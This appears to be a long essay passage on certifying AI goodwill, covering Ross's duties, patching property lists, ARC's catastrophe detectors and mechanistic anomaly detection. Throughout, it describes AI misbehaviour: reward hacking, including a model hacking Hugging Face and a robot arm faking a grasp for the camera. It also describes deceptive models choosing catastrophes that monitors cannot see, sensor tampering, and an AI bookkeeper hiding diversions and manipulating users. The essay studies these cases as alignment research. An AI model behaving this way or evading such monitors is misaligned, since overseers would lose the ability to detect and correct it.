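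McDowell's discussion of rules raises a further difficulty for learning from examples. He borrows a case from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a pupil learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008. Any finite record of correct answers is compatible with a later departure like this. McDowell thinks our confidence that people won't depart in this way rests on a shared human nature and way of life, which an AI system may lack. But he allows in passing that knowledge of a physical mechanism could give us scientific grounds for ruling out such a departure. A good explanation of a network would provide such grounds. It might show that the network will write 1,002 after 1,000, although a person would still have to judge whether its next act was kind.

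Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why non-evaluative descriptions seem unable to fully capture evaluative words. On this view, goodwill is one of many ordinary concepts that are hard to specify because they cannot be codified.

### Duties that conflict

In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a list of duties. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) gives seven: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. Ross called them prima facie duties because each always has some moral weight but none always takes priority. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he considers someone who can relieve another person's distress only by breaking a promise. That person has to judge whether relieving the distress or keeping the promise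 is "more of a duty" in the circumstances.

Judgements that weigh one consideration against another are hard to capture in a list of narrow properties, because a system has to satisfy every item at once. Suppose we score an act by how well it keeps promises, p, and how well it relieves distress, r, and permit it when p + r ≥ 0. Breaking a lunch appointment to help someone injured in a crash scores p = −3 and r = 5, so we permit it. Keeping a solemn promise while a stranger suffers a small disappointment scores p = 5 and r = −3, so we permit that too. If we replace this weighing with separate tests of p and r, each test must accept −3 to permit both acts. The list therefore also permits an act with p = −3 and r = −3, which breaks a promise and leaves someone in distress, although weighing forbids it.

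The list could include p + r ≥ 0 itself as an item. The difficulty arises only when each item concerns a single duty, and a longer list could state what to do when more than one duty applies. Seven duties have 120 combinations of two or more, which a list could cover. But somebody would still have to supply the weights, and Ross did not think a general rule could. *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* quotes him as saying that duties such as keeping promises and repairing wrongs are especially stringent, and that for the rest the decision rests with perception. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, he held that even careful study of a situation yields only a "considered opinion (it is never more)". If he was right, any fixed weights will sometimes give the wrong answer, and the coverage gap will include those cases.

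A list that contains only prohibitions can avoid conflict, because a system can comply with all of them as long as one act remains permitted, and doing nothing usually is. McDowell's account of virtue gives absolute prohibitions some support. He thinks that when courage requires someone to stand firm, the danger stops counting as a reason for a courageous person to run away, so they do not weigh it against the duty. But he does not think anyone can settle in advance which concern should prevail in every situation, which is what the writer of an absolute prohibition tries to do.

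### Help that never comes

A list of only prohibitions misses every case in which a well-wisher would help, since even a switched-off computer complies with it. Ross accordingly treats beneficence and not harming others as separate duties. McDowell describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Going to the party would have been less kind, but it would not have broken any prohibition.

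In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if people know only that a robot's changes raise its proxy, the choice with the best worst case is to turn the robot off immediately. In the worst case, the robot could gain a tiny amount ε of a listed attribute while destroying 1/ε of an omitted one. For small enough ε, running the robot for any length of time leaves people worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find this unsatisfying and then assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps to raise a listed one. An explanation of the robot's internals might justify this assumption.

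A list of narrow properties could explicitly require some kinds of help. It could say that every emergency call must bring an ambulance within fifteen minutes, or that nobody in a city may go without clean water for a day. A machine that does nothing would violate these requirements. They are also fairly easy to check and would cover many of the needs that matter most.

However, positive requirements can conflict. If two houses are on fire and there is only one fire engine, no system can get it to both in time, so the list needs a rule about priorities. A system can also satisfy the wording without helping, as when a helpline that must answer every call within a minute plays a recording that asks the caller to hold. McDowell's partygoer could not have worked out from a list of known needs which evening to stay behind. Explicitly requiring help makes the gap smaller, but it leaves out the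 help that depends on noticing what a particular person needs.

### Excluding only catastrophe

Defenders of lists can answer that a list only needs to exclude catastrophe, not secure goodwill, as in Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis. This is the main defence, and it works much better against some of the five arguments than others.

This defence almost completely answers the argument from omitted help, since a machine that does nothing does not kill everyone. It would not stop anyone else from doing so, but that is a different task. The defence also answers most of the argument from conflict. Ordinary work rarely requires a choice between keeping a promise and endangering humanity, so strict prohibitions on catastrophic acts would seldom get in the way. Hard choices between two grave risks would remain, such as whether to release a barely tested vaccine during a deadly pandemic.

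The argument from uncodifiability is somewhat weaker here. "Everyone is dead" describes an outcome in non-moral terms, and people seldom disagree about whether it applies. "Humanity has permanently lost control of its future" is much harder to specify. People who delegate most decisions might still be in control if they could take them back, but whether they really could is a matter of judgement.

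How well the defence handles omitted values depends on what the list prohibits. Prohibitions on methods, such as releasing a particular toxin or opening a particular dam, can be narrow, but a capable system might find a method that nobody listed. A prohibition on an outcome, such as a million deaths, covers every method but is not narrow, because checking it requires an accurate model of the world. Neither kind of prohibition protects values that survival does not require. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a strong optimiser that settled into a final state would push all of these values to their minimum, so people might survive with little else that they value.

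The defence is weakest against the argument from combinations. Gradual disempowerment could be catastrophic even if none of the steps leading to it were. To exclude it, a list would need a broad property of the whole course of events, like the one about the share of decisions that people still make.

Even a perfect list of this kind would not certify goodwill. A system could comply with it while lying to its users, cheating them and ignoring their needs, as long as the harm fell short of a catastrophe. It could also treat people well only to gain a good reputation, which McDowell would not count as kindness. People may still reasonably value a certificate against catastrophe above any other, because they can recover from a rude or unhelpful machine but not from extinction.

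### Adding a property after each failure

Developers can start using a list before it is complete and add a property each time they discover a failure. Whether this would eventually close the coverage gap depends partly on how many kinds of failure there are.

Two AI systems could each do something bad that isn't on the list in one conversation out of 10,000, yet differ in how easily their lists can be completed. Suppose the first has ten kinds of unlisted failure, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per conversation. In a million conversations, each kind will occur about ten times, so the developers will almost certainly discover all ten and can add properties that rule them out. If the second has a million kinds, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, its developers will see about 100 failures in a million conversations, nearly all of different kinds. Adding 100 properties to cover them will reduce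 the rate of unlisted failures by only 0.01%.

This comparison favours patching because it assumes that the developers recognise every failure, that each new property covers every failure of its kind, and that the remaining failures stay as rare as before. The last assumption need not hold for an optimiser. Suppose a system always chooses the highest-scoring plan that its list permits, and 1,000 harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one. Each new property removes one harmful plan, and the system moves on to the next. After 999 additions, it still does harm every time. Yudkowsky's example of the second-storey window illustrates this, since the owner forbids explosions and his mother dies in a fall instead.

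Some failures would also prevent anyone from adding the missing property, such as a catastrophe that kills or disempowers the people who maintain the list. Similarly, in the story of the Outcome Pump, the device strongly avoids futures in which its owner presses its Emergency Regret Button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach the button.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do prove that repeated correction can work under certain conditions. Their method uses what they call the sensitivity of an attribute, which is the rate at which it raises utility divided by the rate at which it uses up resources:

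(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The person puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, lets the robot work briefly, then recalculates. In the website example, well-being always has a sensitivity of 1, while revenue has a sensitivity of 5 divided by revenue. When revenue is 2, its sensitivity is 2.5, so raising it is worthwhile. When revenue reaches 5, the two sensitivities are equal and utility peaks, so the owner should stop the robot. If the robot can also leave unmentioned attributes unchanged, a related procedure leads to the best possible state.

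The guarantee holds only if the robot is efficient, slow enough for people to react, and unable to interfere with their corrections. The person must also know how much every attribute matters at each stage, including attributes the proxy leaves out. The website's owner could stop at the right moment only because he was already watching well-being. Developers who add properties after failures usually know much less, because they learn that a value was missing only when its loss becomes visible.

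Developers can at least estimate whether they are running out of new kinds of failure. Suppose reviewers sort 100 bad acts by kind and find that 90 are the only examples of their kind. Under the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, about 90% of further bad acts would be of new kinds, so patching would have barely begun. If only 2 of the 100 were the only examples of their kind, the figure would be about 2%. The estimate assumes that later failures arise in the same way as earlier ones, so it would not apply to a system that found a way around each new property.

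## Using an evaluator's verdict as the target

A developer who cannot define goodwill might still find an evaluator that recognises it. Suppose a second neural network reads a model's output together with the question "Would someone who wished people well have done this?" and ends its answer with yes or no. Benevolence has no agreed test, but "this network answers yes" is as exact as "this text contains the string", because a network is only a list of weights and a rule for calculating with them. The developer can therefore keep the quantity from the forbidden string example,

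E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D,

and let C return 1 whenever the evaluator answers no.

A statement about an evaluator's verdict is exact only when the developer has fixed everything the verdict depends on, including the evaluator's weights, the wording of the question and how long the evaluator may think. If the evaluator searches the scientific literature or runs experiments, the developer must also specify a model of the world in which it does so. A certificate about human reviewers' approval would concern a model of the reviewers, because people are not formal objects.

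The fixed test makes this property precise, and the test's complexity keeps it from being narrow. That complexity also makes the estimate harder, because an explanation has to cover the evaluator as well as the model. ARC treats the two as one larger network. If the evaluator runs for an hour on an answer the model produced in a second, most of the computation to explain is the evaluator's.

### ARC's scheme

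ARC describes a simple version of this idea in which the evaluator is a catastrophe detector.

1. Build a detector C, for example from several copies of GPT-5 that deliberate together and investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious.
2. Search for a distribution D over inputs on which the detector fires as often as possible.
3. At the same time, train M so that the detector fires as rarely as possible on D.

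In symbols, the developer is looking for the model that achieves

min over M of max over D of E[C(M(x))].

ARC's example of M is an engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. Suppose the search finds that the detector fires more often on projects that combine explosive gases with a tight deadline. Training makes the assistant more careful with those projects, and the search is repeated to find whatever now causes the most alarms. After enough rounds, alarms become too rare to find by running the assistant, so both the search and the training need an estimate of the alarm rate.

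ARC points out that the detector might take much longer to run than the model, which would make it impractical to check every output and block the bad ones. Blocking an output could also be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative.

ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though undesirable, does not. The detector must have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and it must be possible to find a useful model that almost never triggers it. A detector that flagged everything would catch every catastrophe, but only a useless model could avoid triggering it.

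ARC's default design for the detector uses a weaker AI system that people already trust and gives it several advantages over the stronger system. The detector has more time, so it can examine each part of a proposed action in detail. It can also question the stronger system about each part's purpose and look for inconsistencies in the answers, run its own experiments, and flag anything it does not understand. If the stronger system proposed a chemical plant, for example, the detector could ask what a particular valve was for, then calculate whether that purpose required a valve of that size. ARC says it does not currently know how to build a detector that meets both of its conditions.

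### How much a detection rate establishes

Let b be the probability that the model does something bad, f the probability that the evaluator flags what it does, and s the probability that the evaluator flags an act given that it is bad. The probability of a bad act that the evaluator flags is sb. This cannot exceed f, which covers all flagged acts, so

b ≤ f / s.

Suppose a developer has a certificate that f is at most 10⁻⁹.

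| Detection rate s | Upper limit on the true rate b |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1, which any probability satisfies |
| 0 | no bound |

At this flagged rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about one alarm every hundred days. If s were 10⁻⁶, as many as 10,000 conversations a day could still contain a bad act.

A poor evaluator can still be useful if the estimator is good enough. With s at 10⁻⁶, a developer could show that b is at most 10⁻⁹ by certifying that f is at most 10⁻¹⁵. Sampling could never confirm so low a rate, but an explanation might. ARC has a similar hope for an AI that guards a vault and might tamper with the sensors. Even a skilled tamperer might make a detectable mistake one time in a trillion, so by estimating and reducing the probability of detectable tampering, developers might produce an AI that protects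 its sensors. They could do this without any examples of sophisticated tampering to train on.

The hope fails if s is 0. ARC warns that a deceptive model might be able to identify catastrophic actions that the detector has no chance of recognising. It could then take only those actions, and no estimate of the flagged rate would distinguish it from a harmless model.

False alarms limit how far training can lower the flagged rate. ARC suggests that some harmless actions might confuse a detector, much as altered pictures make image classifiers give wrong answers. Suppose that even a perfectly benign model triggers a false alarm with probability 10⁻⁷, and that nobody can train this away without making the model useless. The flagged rate then cannot fall below 10⁻⁷. With s at 0.99, the bound on b is still about 10⁻⁷, but with s at 10⁻⁶ it rises to 1 in 10. The false alarms would also hide a deceptive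 model whose flagged catastrophes occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁹.

Training can also change s. Suppose a model commits obvious bad acts with probability 10⁻⁴, of which the evaluator flags 99%, and subtle ones with probability 10⁻⁶, of which it flags 0.1%. The evaluator then flags about 98% of all bad acts. Now suppose training makes the obvious acts a million times rarer but leaves the subtle ones alone, and the model learns no new ways to fool the evaluator. Nearly all the remaining bad acts are subtle, so s drops to about 0.1%. A developer who still used the old 98% would conclude that b was at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, when it was really about 10⁻⁶, nearly 900 times higher.

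Measuring s is hard. Testers can plant bad acts among ordinary ones and count how many the evaluator flags. If it flags 990 out of 1,000, they can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least about 98% of acts like those. If it flags none, the true s could be anything from 0 to about 0.3%, which gives no bound on b. But testers can plant only acts they know to be bad, and the acts that matter most may be ones only a more capable system would think of.

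### Evaluators under pressure

Recent incidents show what can happen when capable systems work under an evaluator, although they don't give a value for s. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. He thinks a smarter model could try to take over the US government without any conceptually surprising change.

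A commenter on the post complains that developers supervise their best models so poorly that they take weeks to notice the models hacking outside companies. This is weak evidence against ARC's detector, since by the commenter's account no slow and careful evaluator was examining what the models did. But in practice s depends on whether anyone runs the evaluator and what information it receives, as well as on its judgement.

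Christiano expects the pressure on evaluators to grow. He argues that penalising bad behaviour in training could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty, and he thinks evidence from the last few years has made this more likely. Such a model is like the program in the second section that works out which answer its developers will score highest. Training on an evaluator's verdict rewards that program as much as one that tries to help, so even a certificate of near-universal approval would not show that the model had goodwill.

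Another participant in that discussion asks why a model could not learn to game the explanations too. Someone replies on ARC's behalf that ordinary training can penalise a model only for what it does on the training inputs, so a hostile model need only behave well there, whereas a mechanistic estimate could also penalise it for what it would do elsewhere. This is a good answer for a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave, as long as the evaluator would recognise the misbehaviour. It doesn't help with bad acts that the evaluator would approve of in any year, because even an accurate estimate of how often the evaluator would flag the model's acts would be low.

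An evaluator can go wrong even when nobody is trying to fool it. The same participant describes a small experiment with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe had to classify whether one equation implied another, and a proof checker had verified the right answers. It did well when the problems were presented one way, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on templates with nearly the same meaning. The probe had apparently learned something about the presentation instead of the mathematics, and a test that used only one presentation would not have revealed this. The experiment is informal, and a probe is much cruder than a system that deliberates.

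### Asking what an investigation would find

An evaluator could judge what people would find if they looked into an output's consequences, instead of judging the output by reading it. Christiano proposes this in the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, in reply to someone who asks how an explanation would reveal that a chess program had decided not to play well.

He answers that one would never learn that the program was not trying, because the word "trying" would never appear in the system's outputs. One would instead ask how likely the program was to win a given game. If it wins 90% of its games when it tries and 40% when it does not, a good explanation has to include whatever causes the difference, so the estimate will fall in the games where it is not trying. Similarly, for an AI that attempts to seize power, one would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people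 investigated the incident, and the estimate should rise sharply when the attempt begins.

Predicting what an evaluator would conclude later has an advantage over asking it to read a proposal now. Winer mentions chemical compounds that make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. If the model has learned of the damage and the evaluator has not, the evaluator may approve a plan to manufacture them. An investigation ten years later would find the damage, and an estimator could predict that finding now if it were given the chemistry. Winer hopes it would be, because ARC plans to add every fact the model learns in training to the estimator's advice. The evaluator would then only need to recognise damage when it saw it, which is much easier than foreseeing it.

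Christiano states the exception himself. An AI might take over in such a way that people would not notice even if they investigated. In that case the estimated probability would stay low, and it would be accurate. To reduce this danger, he suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and held a large investigation at the moment when it would be most damning. One could write this as

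max over t of P(an investigation at time t finds something horribly wrong).

Suppose an AI bookkeeper diverts money for a year and then destroys the records. An investigation in the sixth month would find the transfers, but one in the thirteenth might find nothing. Taking the maximum over t means that the sixth-month finding still counts after the records are gone. It does not help if the diversion never leaves a trace that people could recognise.

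Christiano thinks answering this kind of question would achieve most of what people want and would require solving the core difficulties of alignment, but he calls it far from bulletproof. Going further would require referring to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations, and he says the philosophical work for that remains to be done.

A commenter asks whether the research assumes that somebody can tell when short-run behaviour leads to long-run catastrophe. A later investigation could catch slow harm, but the estimator would then have to predict the world over a longer period, including the people who carry out the investigation. Choosing t therefore means choosing this period, which the second section listed among the decisions that a specification requires.

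### A function that scores goodness

Even an evaluator that caught every catastrophe would say nothing about whether a model treated people kindly. For that, one would need the function that Winer wants, which scores the goodness of outputs or of states of the world. If G is such a function and h(M, W) is the history that results when the model acts in surroundings W, a certificate might state that

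P(G(h(M, W)) < τ) ≤ ε,

meaning that the score falls below some acceptable level τ with probability at most ε.

Winer does not expect anyone to write G as a set of rules, because no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality, a problem people have grappled with for years and perhaps millennia. He says the best current plans combine two kinds of deference. An AI can defer to the user's future self, which he calls corrigibility, or to its own guess about what an idealised version of the user would decide, which he calls indirect normativity. With either kind, G represents somebody's judgement of what is good, so nobody has to define goodness directly.

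Winer suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, ARC could use them to train a model towards either target. But he admits that ARC has not done the work to find out how, and he expects it to be years before anyone can test the methods. He blames the neglect partly on a shortage of qualified people, since productive work on the problem requires both a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent understanding of alignment research more widely.

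### Deferring to the user's later judgement

The version of indirect normativity that Winer finds most plausible stays close to corrigibility and doesn't involve the science-fiction committee of the thousand greatest minds. The AI would use a person's current preferences to keep them safe and help them learn about the world, and would leave the hard questions to their future self. For example, someone might want their savings protected but be unsure whether to leave the money to a niece or a charity. The AI would protect the savings, answer questions about the charity and wait for the person to decide.

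An AI that wants a favourable judgement later can get one by improving the world or by influencing the judge. Winer says that separating these requires decoupled feedback, so that the AI acts to improve the world, as the user will eventually judge it, without influencing the user to judge it favourably. He insists that this is a real technical problem that ARC's tools would need to engage with.

Suppose an AI looks after a house with a leaking roof. It can repair the roof or gradually persuade the homeowner to like the leaks.

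| What the AI does | Rating by the homeowner after the AI's influence | Rating by the homeowner without that influence |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the roof | 8 | 8 |
| Persuades the homeowner to like leaks | 9 | 2 |

With ordinary feedback, the AI gets more reward by persuading the homeowner. Its reward is R(u_a, h_a), where u_a is the homeowner as the AI's action a has left them and h_a is what happens to the house. One simple form of decoupled feedback instead uses R(u₀, h_a), where u₀ is the homeowner as they would have been without the AI's influence. The AI's action then affects the reward only through what happens to the house.

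This simple form removes too much. We defer to someone's later judgement because they will have learned something by then, and some of what they learn will come from the AI. If it shows the homeowner photographs of rotten beams, they may decide that the whole roof needs replacing. They would be right to change their mind, but u₀ does not take the photographs into account. To keep this sort of influence and exclude manipulation, somebody has to tell the two apart, and an AI can manipulate a person even with true information, by choosing which facts to show and when.

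The formula also doesn't stop the AI from tampering with the evidence. The AI could paint over the damp patches and send pictures of a dry ceiling, and a homeowner it had never tried to persuade would still rate them highly. Winer's own example is a system that hacks the cameras to make the universe look good. He hopes that ARC could one day catch this by checking what made it look good.

If G uses the judgement of a person whom the AI can influence or deceive, certifying a high score would not rule out that the person is content while their house rots. If G instead uses u₀, the certificate depends on a model of how that person would have thought in circumstances that never occurred.

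### Deferring to an idealised judgement

The best-known proposal for an idealised judge is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but would not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have asked for his volition, as distinct from his decision to ask for box A.

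Yudkowsky then extends the idea from simple facts to character. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If Fred were more like the person he wishes to be, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. For humanity as a whole, he wants an AI to act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

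Yudkowsky knows that such a prediction may not give a clear answer, and names three ways in which it can become unreliable.

- Spread means that the result is unpredictable. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle means that the result contradicts itself. Fred might not want the banana if he got it, and complain if he did not.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would readily accept box B after a short explanation, but a very distant version of him might want things that he found incomprehensible.

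The AI would act only where many people's volitions agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wants the AI to require much more agreement before steering humanity into a specific future than before preventing something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

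Under Yudkowsky's plan, when the prediction of humanity's volition becomes too chaotic, the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down. An evaluator built on this plan would need to be able to answer "undecided" as well as yes and no, and a certificate would have to state how "undecided" counts. If it counted as approval, a model could score well by confining itself to acts on which humanity's volition is unclear. If it counted as disapproval, few ambitious acts would pass, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's intention.

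Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists the conditions more compactly. People would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did and consider all the arguments. They would also know themselves perfectly and have more self-control. The AI would then do what most existing people would predictably agree on wanting if they were changed in this way. Yudkowsky proposes this target only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI to something complicated.

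None of this is a formal definition yet. In 2004 Yudkowsky described the procedure that turns knowledge about Fred into Fred's volition only as "something complicated", and said he would probably replace spread, muddle and distance with better principles. He also warned that a procedure's name is no evidence of what it does, since one could replace Fred with a potted plant, read Fred's wishes from the waving of its leaves, and still call the result his extrapolated volition.

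Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply the missing precision. According to the essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, his approach is to model a single human brain mathematically and specify an environment in which the modelled brain will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal, U, is whatever utility function the brain eventually settles on. The essay compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That definition is short and exact, although nobody can count that many primes, and the hope is that an AI could at least approximate U in a similar way.

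The comparison is apt, but it makes the verdict seem somewhat easier to estimate than it is. Mathematicians can estimate n very well without counting, because a theorem describes how often primes occur among large numbers. Nothing comparable describes the conclusions of a brain that has thought about ethics for centuries. An estimator would have to predict those conclusions and then how the certified model's actions would score by them.

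*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that proposals of this kind formalise how to safely delegate the extrapolation of values to simulated people, when they should formalise the extrapolation itself. It would instead use neuroscience to discover how humans make decisions, and then use decision theory to idealise that decision procedure by the procedure's own standards. An AI would use the result as its values.

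Letting an evaluator decide what counts as goodwill makes the target precise enough for a certificate, but the verdict then depends on the choice of brain, its environment and the time allowed. Somebody who reflected for centuries might become wiser or might become obsessed with one idea, and two people might reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid part of this risk by modelling how people influence one another, rather than extrapolating the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell.

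Christiano said that, to his knowledge, his formalisation was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The commenter on *Returning to ARC* who argued that alignment is a relation sees all such targets as the same evasion. He says alignment researchers repeatedly move the problem into an abstraction, such as a reward function, a catastrophe detector or a preference oracle, and hope it will do most of the aligning. This criticism is too harsh on evaluators that people can run, because reviewers can compare a detector's verdicts with their own on thousands of cases and correct its mistakes. They could not do this with the word "benevolent" alone.

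The criticism is stronger against idealised judges, because nobody can run one to see what it decides. If a certificate showed that the idealised Fred approved of an outcome the real Fred found appalling, Fred could not tell from the certificate whether his ideal self had understood something he had missed or the procedure had gone wrong.

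## Defining good behaviour by its causes in trusted examples

A developer can also try to avoid defining good behaviour at all, even by deferring to a judge. They collect examples in which they trust the model behaved well, find an explanation of why it did, and then flag any later output that looks good but has a different cause. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. If this worked for goodwill, the developer would not have to define goodwill, as long as the model acted from it in the trusted examples.

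In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC compares this approach to how factories check their products when they know that most are good but can't say exactly what makes one bad. They measure every item and hold back any that is far from the average. ARC's version would examine the processing inside a model instead of its output. An ordinary answer with an unusual cause would count as an anomaly, but a very strange question that the model handles in its usual way would not.

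### The diamond in the vault

ARC developed the idea for a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Rewarding answers that people believe doesn't solve this because, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, it doesn't favour telling the truth over telling people what they think is the truth. A similar problem arises when people judge actions by how they look. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball (Neyman, 2023, *Heuristic Arguments*).

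Christiano set out the approach in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. In the pictures, millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and nothing changes from one frame to the next. The explanation for these regularities is that light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms.

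Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms did not stay in place. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not restore the explanation. Atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances don't move them, but here the swap was a very large disturbance that happened to leave an identical arrangement.

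Let f(x) be a number that the model computes for input x, such as how likely the diamond is to appear safe. On the trusted examples, f varies around its average E[f]. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted examples.

A real explanation would contain many mechanisms, and the developer would not know which of them were bad. The table shows an invented case.

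| Why the diamond appeared safe | Nights out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 9,000 |
| A guard stopped the thief | 995 |
| The thief got lost in the building | 4 |
| Somebody tampered with the cameras | 1 |

Suppose the developer can't tell which rows are bad, but is confident that bad reasons account for at most ε = 0.1% of the nights. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the nights might be the complete set of good ones. Every such set must include the first two rows, but can omit either or both of the others. On a new night, the algorithm looks for such a set that fails to explain why the diamond appears safe, and raises an alarm if it finds one.

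The algorithm would therefore catch tampering, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a thief got lost. ARC gives an extreme example with a billion equally common harmless mechanisms and an ε of one in a billion. The algorithm could omit any one of these mechanisms, so every night would look suspicious. A smaller ε would fix this, but the developer would then need cleaner examples.

The method also assumes that some efficient algorithm can tell the mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its best hard case from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n, for a randomly chosen a. All prime numbers pass. A few non-prime numbers, such as 561, also pass for every a, but a small change to the test separates them from the primes. In the discussion below *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano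 says he knows of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient algorithm can't tell apart, but he has no general argument that none exist.

### Safe distillation

ARC often works on a simpler case called safe distillation. David Matolcsi, the sceptical former ARC researcher, describes a trusted model T that reasons at length before it answers, and a smarter model U that learns to give the same answers much faster. U might behave well only until it recognises that training is over. An anomaly is any case in which U's answer differs from the one T would have given. The detector must find these cases in about the time U takes, so it can't run T.

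This might be possible because U learned to solve the same problems as T. Even when U gives a different answer, the information needed to predict T's answer may still be somewhere inside U. One vague plan at ARC was to match parts of U with the parts of T that do the same job.

Matolcsi is very pessimistic about this plan. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is the standard exhaustive search, which follows every line of play to the end and would take an astronomical amount of time. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which part of the network would correspond to which part of the search. If T can also look things up on the internet or ask people, an explanation of why T and U agree would have to cover what is on the internet and how people answer.

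For goodwill, T might take a day to evaluate whether someone who wished the user well would advise them to accept a job, while U answers in a second. This defines an anomaly precisely, but only by using T's verdict as the standard, so T is an evaluator with all the limits described in the previous section. Safe distillation also works better for questions with one right answer than for conversations in which many different replies would be kind.

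### Trusted examples of goodwill

Without a model like T, the developer needs examples in which the model itself acted from goodwill. Records of kind people would not be enough, because the explanation is about the mechanisms inside this network, and a human brain works differently.

The developer can check a trusted example of a safe diamond by opening the vault and looking. Checking that a user benefited from a model's advice is harder but possible. However, the benefit doesn't show whether the model wanted to help or only wanted a high score. The developer would want examples in which the model gave something up to be kind, or in which it believed that nobody was watching. Even these would not be conclusive, since a model that wanted people's trust for some later purpose might make that sacrifice, and a capable model might realise that somebody was watching.

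Xu discusses the same difficulty for the diamond in his interview with Filan, saying that it's complicated to know whether the trusted examples are clean and that he doesn't quite know the answer. One idea is to start from an untrained network, whose random actions can't amount to a plan to fool the cameras, and ask whether the diamond appears under the trained model for the same reason. This doesn't carry over to goodwill, because an untrained network can neither be kind nor pretend to be.

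The developer must also decide what "the same reason" means in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the trusted examples show a model comforting bereaved people and helping them with paperwork, and then a user writes that somebody is blackmailing them with a fabricated video. A useful reply can have the same reason as the examples if that reason was "work out what would benefit this person, and do it", but not if it was "follow the routine for bereavement".

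Xu hopes explanations will pick out general procedures like the second. His example is a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them by the same method, the detector should not flag it. This could work for kindness if the model has a general procedure for finding out what benefits people, which it could apply to the blackmail case. If the model has many separate habits instead, none of them might extend to the new case, and it would be unclear which habit to compare a kind reply with.

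However, a model can use the same procedure as in the trusted examples and still be unkind. It might aim to satisfy its users, which was also good for them in every trusted example, and later praise a user's disastrous investment because the praise would satisfy that user. Ramana Kumar raised a similar worry about the diamond. The model's internal counterpart of "the object stays put" might match ours in training and differ afterwards, while the original explanation still applied. Christiano replied that he could not construct a concrete case and suspected that none existed, but it is easy to construct one in which satisfying people is not good for them.

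### "For the normal reason, for any reason"

ARC has a partial answer to the problem of new situations. The commenter Vaniver pointed out that nobody could say a new drug cured a cancer "for the normal reason" if no drug had ever cured that cancer. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, that they are healthy, but can be healthy for any reason. Xu says the diamond always stands for a person who is alive, healthy and happy. He wants an AI to be free to protect people in new ways, such as deflecting a meteor.

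To separate the two requirements, ARC would use at least two sensors. Suppose a diamond is in the vault half the time, and a camera and a pressure plate each detect it. If the sensors were unrelated, both would register a diamond a quarter of the time, but they both do so half the time because the diamond affects them both. An explanation of the trusted examples has to include this common cause, but it can omit the case in which both sensors go wrong at once, because that almost never happened.

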